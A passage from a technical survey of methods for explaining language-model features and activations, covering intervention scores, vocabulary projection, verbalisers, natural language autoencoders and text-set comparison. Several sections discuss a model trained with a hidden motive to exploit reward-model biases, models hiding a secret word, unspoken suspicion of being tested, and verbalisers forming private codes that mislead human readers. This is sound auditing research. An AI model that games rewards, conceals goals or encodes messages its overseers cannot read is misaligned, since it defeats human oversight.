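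Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by how far the intervention moves the model's predictions:

σ = E_x [ Σ_v p(v | x) log( p(v | x) / p′(v | x) ) ]

The sum, taken over all tokens v, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal next-token probabilities p and the altered ones p′. It is zero when the intervention changes nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 in their output test. If an intervention raises one word's probability from 1% and lowers all the others in proportion, a divergence of 0.25 corresponds to raising the word to about 26%, and 0.5 to about 42%. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues adjust the intervention until its KL divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value, and they compare scores only at equal values.

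In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder features scored higher than random directions, especially under stronger interventions. The features also scored higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features that a pipeline based on activating text would discard as uninterpretable had effects that were easy to describe. Scores were low throughout the early layers, probably because many layers separate those features from the output.

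### Reading the weights on both sides

Vocabulary projection uses a feature's direction but not its encoder weights, which determine when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare these weights with the model's token embeddings. For feature i, with encoder weights e_i and direction d_i, they compute two lists of token scores:

input scores = W_E · e_i

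output scores = W_U · Norm(d_i)

W_E holds the embeddings, one per row, and Norm is the model's final rescaling. The first list estimates which tokens activate the feature, and the second estimates which tokens the feature promotes. Neither list requires a corpus or an explainer.

In this analysis, a feature counts as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling, the model represents those tokens by similar vectors, and a few tokens dominate the scores. Based on output scores, an average of 24% of features per layer met all three conditions in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, and the one for Gemma 2 2B ranged from 10% to 50% as the thresholds changed. The spelling condition is also narrow. A feature that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" would probably fail it, even though a person would easily recognize them as holiday destinations.

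The pattern across layers is more reliable because it changed little with different thresholds. In Gemma, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, based on the output scores, almost no features are semantic in the first layers and over half are in the last. Based on the input scores, many are semantic in the early layers but hardly any are after the first third of the model. The two lists differ less in Gemma because it uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U.

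To check the output scores, Liu and Deng set semantic features to zero on the prompts that activated them most strongly. This changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for non-semantic features active at the same position. The semantic features were at their peak, while the others only had to be active, so part of the difference may reflect stronger activations. Still, a gap this large is decent evidence that semantic features really do affect the logits of their projected tokens.

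Many of the remaining features may have effects that don't show up directly in words. The next layer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model uses at each position. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should affect this selection. Removing one of them changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature did, with median ratios from 9 to over 2,000. An explainer that reads only exemplars or output tokens cannot discover this kind of role.

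### Whether activations show which features matter

A researcher who wants to change a particular behaviour often first looks for features whose activations correlate with it. Guo and colleagues tested this approach in October 2026 on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A score based on activations ranked 39 features by their importance for the task. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how often such rankings fail to match the features' effects on the output.

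They also give a simple case in which ordinary text misleads. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in ordinary text, and the output is x₂. A regression of the output on x₁ has a slope of 1, which suggests that raising x₁ by one unit would raise the output by the same amount. But raising x₁ alone has no effect. More ordinary text would not reveal this, because x₁ and x₂ would still be equal.

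The remedy is to use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation vector changes:

α = E[ Δ · ∇F ]

Here F is the output of interest (such as the log-probability of the right answer), ∇F is its gradient, and Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations. Computing α takes one backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights.

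For features selected by their activations, α was typically only 3–5% as large as the slope from a linear fit. When Guo and colleagues steered features by small amounts, the real effects matched the gradient almost exactly. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an appreciable estimated effect where the fit predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were active only at earlier tokens, while the fit used activations at the last token.

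In every combination of model and task, switching off sets of features chosen by α had a larger average effect than switching off sets chosen by correlation. The advantage of α over the more sophisticated importance score was less consistent and disappeared on Gemma 2 2B. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes, so the estimate was badly off for most features when the steering was five times a feature's maximum activation.

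The study did not test written explanations, but its argument probably applies to detection and simulation scores too, because these are computed from activations on ordinary text, without any information about the output. Researchers can still use activation scores to find candidates with little compute, then check those candidates with gradients or interventions.

### When the input and output explanations disagree

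Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the exemplar and projection descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the projection description was a broader version of the exemplar description, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

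Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that writes separate descriptions of a feature's input, its output and the connection between them. Of 215 Gemma 2 2B features with good input and output descriptions, 29% had the same meaning in both. Another 64% had different but related meanings, such as a feature that responds to "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations. The other 7% had no established connection, including one that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

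The middle group may be too large, because a language model can find a link between almost any two topics. For example, DAFI links "alone" to "horrible" and "disgusting", reasoning that isolation evokes negative feelings. Two researchers who rated 40 of the connections largely agreed with the automatic scores, but people are also good at inventing links. Shuffling the output descriptions among features would show how often a judge accepts a false connection.

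When the explanations disagree, it makes sense to check first that both are accurate. Vocabulary projection works worse in early layers, so an odd list of tokens there may not reflect what the feature does. TokenChange amplifies a feature in random text, where it may have a different effect than in the contexts that normally activate it. DAFI intervenes in those contexts instead. Its output descriptions scored 67% on DAFI's own measure, compared with 28% for TokenChange. However, DAFI also revised its descriptions to raise that score and used over 150 times as many tokens.

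If tests support both explanations, there is no reason to choose one as the feature's true meaning. A label such as "active on tourism, promotes names of destinations" states both claims, so readers can test each separately. Detecting a topic in text requires the first half, and steering the model requires the second.

The choice of description matters for steering. Arad and colleagues found that few features in Gemma 2 both respond to a set of words and promote the same words. They kept only features that, when amplified, raised the probability of their projected tokens. This filter raised the average score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Their headline two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. *Does higher interpretability imply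 better utility?* (2025) reports that the same kind of filter raised scores on three models from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, and prompting the model still scored higher on AxBench, at about 1.07.

Some features may not have a single output explanation. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts where it was active and compared the changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, usually had several distinct effects, while features involved in context-dependent operations had mostly diffuse effects. For features without a consistent effect, an output explanation should name the contexts in which researchers measured the effect.

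## Models that read the activation vector directly

Excerpts and promoted tokens are only indirect evidence of what a vector represents. Since 2024, researchers have also tried putting the vector into a language model's input and prompting the model to describe it. The distilled explainers of Choi and colleagues still read exemplars, but a model that takes the vector doesn't need a corpus to draw exemplars from. It can also describe a vector that has no exemplars, such as the activation vector at a single token in a conversation.

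A token's embedding has the same number of dimensions as the activation vectors that a model's layers pass on. Researchers can therefore write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The meaning of X is", and replace the embedding of X with the vector they want to explain. The model then continues the sentence as usual. Models used in this way are often called verbalisers.

### Verbalisers without training

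SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, use a model that was not trained for the task. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually evaluate Patchscopes by inserting the vector at each layer in turn and counting a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer, so a 32-layer model gets 32 attempts.

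In the same year, Kharlapenko and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features by inserting a feature's direction. A direction has no natural length, so researchers have to choose how strongly to insert it, and the choice matters a lot. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried five strengths, scaling the direction by factors from 1 to 50, and kept the best explanation for each feature. A language model rated the similarity of these explanations to existing labels at an average of only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

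### Training on questions with known answers

A model can learn from examples to answer questions about activation vectors, but nobody knows in general what an activation vector represents, so correct answers are hard to find. In *LatentQA*, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt took activations from conversations in which an instruction had fixed some property of the assistant's behaviour, so they could base the correct answer on the instruction. In one example, reproduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions logical paradoxes and quantum mechanics.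 The trained model did better than competitive probes (small classifiers that read activations) on tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt.

Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues introduced in December 2025, learn from a wider mix of tasks. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, lists questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. An oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the subject model. After its second layer, the vector r at the placeholder becomes

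r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where h is the activation vector to explain. The added vector always has the same length as r, so nobody has to tune the strength for each case.

Oracles let researchers ask about what interests them, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a single narrow dataset of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

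It is also unclear how much such answers depend on the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues repeated an earlier test that asks questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both subject and verbaliser, LatentQA answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text and the question but no activations. With Ministral 8B, text alone did better than either method. A verbaliser could get these scores by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the subject model lacked, its answers often reflected that knowledge. A verbaliser should therefore have to outperform the same model given only the text and the question.

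### Models that explain their own features

Researchers can also train a verbaliser on features that already have labels. In work that first appeared in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted each feature's direction in place of an embedding and trained several models to produce the feature's label from Neuronpedia. For models with longer vectors, they also trained a projection matrix to convert Llama's vectors to the right length.

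They then tested the models on 1,550 new features and on whole activation vectors. For the second test, they treated the vector as a direction and measured how well the explanation predicted which other tokens had activations pointing in that direction. All the subject vectors in the table come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Explainer | Similarity to existing labels | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
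|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned projection | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SelfIE, best of five strengths | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Existing labels | 1.00 | 0.43 | – |

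Llama 3.1 8B explained its own vectors better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, especially when those vectors were whole activations. It also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final similarity score with 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the full set), compared with 35% for Qwen.

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the model's advantage in explaining its own activations to "privileged access" to its internals. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did equally well, so the advantage probably comes from having similar activation spaces, not from self-explanation itself. The 70B results also support this, since the score on whole activations rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when the researchers first fitted the projection to align the two models' activations.

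They also trained Qwen and Llama to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83% of the time and Llama's 58%, compared with 9% for Qwen without this training. The fine-tuned Qwen may have done better than Llama simply because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert the direction at a middle layer instead. They train only the later layers, so the model's vectors at the insertion layer stay the same as when the autoencoder was trained. They trained their main model, based on Gemma 3 27B, on 48,000 features with Neuronpedia labels. A language model judged that its explanations of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of 1,000 features that met the training standard, 56% of 1,000 that met a stricter one, and 81% of 200 from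 the part of the dictionary prioritised during the dictionary's training. Agreement was 1–3% for the untrained model, and training on just 1,500 examples raised it to between 36% and 74%.

The trained model also worked on another dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 57% and 66%. This could save a lot of work, because the usual pipeline has to reprocess a corpus for every new dictionary. The model did worse on features in later layers, and agreement fell to about 25% on the two larger test sets in layer 53.

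An explanation can match its label and still be wrong, because the labels came from top exemplars and some may be too narrow. The researchers had also removed features whose exemplars shared no clear pattern. Sometimes the new explanation was better than the label. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser produced "forever", the word on which the feature was most active in every exemplar.

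A feature's direction does not include its encoder weights, so an explanation based on the direction may describe what the feature adds to the model's activations better than it describes which texts activate the feature.

### One activation or every input

These verbalisers can describe either a feature or a single activation vector. Researchers can use an explanation of a feature, such as "names of rivers", to predict where the feature will activate in any text, and can test it on new excerpts. An activation vector belongs to one token in one context, so its explanation is specific to that context. For example, a vector from the end of a line of poetry might be explained as "planning to rhyme with rabbit", but researchers couldn't use that explanation to predict the vector for the same word in a newspaper article.

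The vector may also be the sum of many features, so a few words will rarely describe it fully. The explanation concerns only this one case, which leaves detection and fuzzing no other cases to test it on, so researchers need a different way to evaluate it.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic proposed judging an explanation by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models:

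- The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs a vector. It is a copy of the subject model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map at the end.

Training tries to minimise

L = E_h E_z ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation vector scaled to length 1, z is an explanation sampled from the verbaliser, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

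FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average guess had a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the subject model, but training them directly from those copies was unstable and produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

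The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from explanations to activations. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words, and gradients of the reconstruction error can't pass through them. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.22. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two with errors of 0.22 more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

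After this training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Their explanations also became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The method generates a separate explanation for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

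### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

The reconstructor acts as a scorer, as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues, but it predicts a whole vector instead of one neuron's activations. GPT-4 read explanations as ordinary English, whereas the reconstructor learns alongside the verbaliser and can adapt to whatever the verbaliser writes.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "Tuesday" and "rabbit" in everything it wrote. A reconstructor that swapped them back would produce the same vectors and get the same score, but a person would read false explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a related distinction between text that is enough to identify an activation and text that describes it faithfully.

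That 2026 paper also points out that the reconstructor's vector comes from a model that has processed a fixed prompt containing a description, so the model's state differs from the one described.

False details in an explanation also don't increase the reconstruction error if the reconstructor ignores them. Some true statements don't reduce the error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the explanation correctly states that it is horizontal. The explanation doesn't specify left or right, and the two cancel out on average, so the reconstructor's expected error is the same as with no explanation.

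It is less clear how often verbalisers develop private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the Claude NLAs relied mainly on ordinary meaning. But in early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description was always known. All five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor depended on it much less. Denamganaï tested two released NLAs in a similar way and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

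The warm start may affect whether an NLA's explanations are true more than the later training does. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA was given a warm start with implausible explanations. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard NLA, but judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

### False specifics

The explanations contain many false details. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a plausible source that did not appear in it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones,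 but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors reliably.

Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. In other tests, it used only the explanation to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and to pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

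| Subject model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The text supported only 7% to 24% of the claims, yet the explanations almost always contained enough information to pick out the right continuation. This is possible because a wrong name can still be a good clue. For a text giving Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are false, but they indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and two resemble the surname. Some unsupported claims may also accurately describe the model's internal state, which a check against the text cannot establish.

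Findings differ on whether training increases false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, although the writing got worse. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved.

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on such details by changing one claim at a time in explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test missed many cases where the activation was known to contain the information. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and fell sharply when the content words were hidden, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist.

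### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

If an explanation describes something the subject model uses, editing the explanation should help change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

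They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

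The edit contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations produced a vector that made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than a random vector. This is better evidence that the reconstructor can translate a change in meaning into a change in the model's activations. It is weaker evidence that the rest of each explanation was true. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

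### Auditing with NLAs

Anthropic developed NLAs partly to investigate models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The explanations did not need to be reliable in this case because the researchers could check the hypothesis themselves.

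Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. The model exploited supposed biases in the reward models that grade responses during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model to find the motivation behind its odd habits. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

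That is a clear improvement, though most attempts still failed. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, and explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about the supposed biases. Some of its explanations may have come from this knowledge instead of the activation, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues would warn. This may not matter to an auditor, since the subject model had the same knowledge.

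Another use is to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions, where the model never expressed suspicion. The rate for ordinary conversations was below 1%. The rate in tests tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion. These results support using the method to compare tests, but the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. In a test involving blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than those in which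 the model expressed suspicion in its written reasoning.

A verbaliser can also help show how fine-tuning changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned model and had an NLA explain the difference. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models.

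### Can someone tell a true account from a false one?

An auditor needs explanations that help reject plausible but false accounts, and NLA training never tests this directly. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 90 conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two details. A language model ranked the accounts using only an NLA explanation. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the explanations, at 19%.

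The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, scoring 58–74% for Qwen across methods. This fits the finding that their themes are more reliable than their details.

An auditor can read the conversation, so explanations are most valuable for facts that are not in it. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and a language model recovered little of the information from the explanations.

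Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also got limited results on hints. Longer training and changes to the NLA did not improve the results much, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe suggests that the information is sometimes in the activations but does not reach the text, although the two studies used different models and kinds of hint.

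Bazzani and Mossing had more success with facts that a model cannot readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. NLAs beat the text-only baseline here, unlike the earlier methods that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested. The verbaliser had first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, which may account for part of the advantage. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so an auditor could ask a better model these questions instead.

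### Training for truth as well as reconstruction

Better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose sharply during the first 100 training steps. After that, explanations became less informative about a book's period and how the model solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Details that matter to an auditor may contribute little to the vector, so the verbaliser learns to use its limited space for other information.

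Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the two-dimensional example, the noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" as the likeliest directions, so knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps the reconstructor choose "right". Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. However, the reward still doesn't measure whether the text supports the claims.

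Bazzani and Mossing added such a check by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the new one described an academic event, probably at a university. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness, although the explanations were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

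## Describing groups of texts and the differences between them

The excerpts that activate a neuron are a group of texts, and explaining the neuron means saying what sets that group apart from other text. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) treated this as one case of a more general task in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, a year before researchers used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. Given any two sets of texts, their method looks for a short statement that is true more often of one set than of the other. The sets might be last year's and this year's posts about a pandemic, or the spam and the ordinary messages in a filter's training data. The method needs only the texts, so it also works when there is no neuron or feature to explain.

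### A proposer and a verifier

One language model, the proposer, reads a few texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the sets differ. A second model, the verifier, then checks each proposal on many more texts. In 2022 the proposer was GPT-3. Its prompt had room for only about five texts from each set, and many of its proposals were poor.

To give GPT-3 informative examples, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart and chose some of the texts it classified most confidently. They varied the examples until they had 60 proposals. The verifier then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, answering questions such as whether text A is more positive than text B. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position. The system kept the five proposals that best separated the sets.

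The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had described one of the classes. The researchers rated by hand whether any of the five proposals came close to a human description. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without a verifier succeeded on 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%, and a fine-tuned proposer with 175 billion parameters reached 76%.

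Sometimes the system's description was better than the human one. Several papers had used a dataset of sentences about films to test whether models can tell subjective text from objective text. The system correctly described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. For a dataset of text messages, it described the spam as containing more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave ten of their own messages with links to a filter trained on this dataset. The filter classified all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links.

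### The difference score

Comparing texts in pairs is awkward, and Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, judge each text separately instead. The score of a statement h is

V(h) = mean of T(h, x) over set A − mean of T(h, x) over set B

where T(h, x) is 1 if the statement is true of text x, 0 if it is false, and something in between if the judge is unsure. Suppose "mentions lack of legroom" is true of 40 of the 50 airline reviews in set A and 10 of the 50 in set B. Then V = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the statement is equally common in both sets.

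This difference is balanced accuracy on a different scale. Someone who used the statement to guess which set a review came from would be correct for 80% of the reviews in set A and 80% of those in set B. In general, the balanced accuracy is (1 + V)/2. The pairwise measure from 2022 equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half. On that measure, the system's descriptions of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences averaged 0.80, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.6. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote his own descriptions, which averaged 0.77. The system's slightly higher score came after he had picked the best of its five descriptions for each cluster, so the two sets of descriptions were about equally good.

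Like balanced accuracy, the difference score can favour statements that are too broad when set B is a random sample. For the cluster of cover-letter requests, "asks for help with a cover letter" might miss a few unclear requests that "asks for help with writing" would cover. The broader statement could then score higher, unless set B contained many other requests about writing.

### New texts and many tests

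With 50 texts in each set, the standard error of the legroom score is √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.08, so a difference of 0.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But real differences are often closer to 0.1, and the standard error would then be about as large as the difference.

Testing many proposed statements can produce false positives, just as testing thousands of features can. If none of 60 proposals described a real difference, about three would still pass a test at p < 0.05. The proposer also writes its statements to fit the texts in its prompt. If three of the five reviews from set A happen to mention a delayed flight, "mentions delays" will look like a real difference on those texts, even if it doesn't hold for the rest.

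The 2023 system therefore splits each set of texts into an exploration half and a validation half. GPT-3 receives a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and proposes 60 statements based on texts from the exploration half. A smaller model, Flan-T5, judges the statements on the same half, and the system discards those with a p-value above 0.001. The validation half is reserved for people to check the remaining statements.

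On a collection of 675 pairs of text sets, the system produced 3,296 discoveries. Checking them was expensive, and Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 on having crowd workers judge just 21. They corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) · q

It then accepts the first k results. The researchers set q, the share of false discoveries they will tolerate, at 10%. Thirteen of the 21 passed.

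The failure rate among all 3,296 is probably higher than 8 in 21, because the researchers picked those 21 by hand as relevant and likely to pass. But some of the eight that failed may be real differences that were too small to detect in fewer than 200 texts.

The automatic scores were also too high. For the five discoveries that the researchers discuss in most detail, Flan-T5 always found a larger difference between the groups of texts than crowd workers did, and it was usually at least twice as large. For example, "mentions lack of legroom" scored 0.38 with Flan-T5 and 0.16 with people. Part of the gap arose because Flan-T5's scores came from the same texts that the system had used to choose its best statements. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 13 discoveries, so the model's scores were more useful for ranking statements than for estimating the size of a difference.

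The researchers also built 300 pairs of artificial sets that differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the stated goal. For example, if the goal is to compare topics, one set might be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the top statement was correct in 27% of cases. That figure fell to 15% without the goal and to 8% without the checking step. Current models would surely do better, but these results show how much a system can gain from checking its own proposals.

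Even a statement that passes every test describes only a correlation. For example, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women may mention people of all kinds more often.

### Clustering by description

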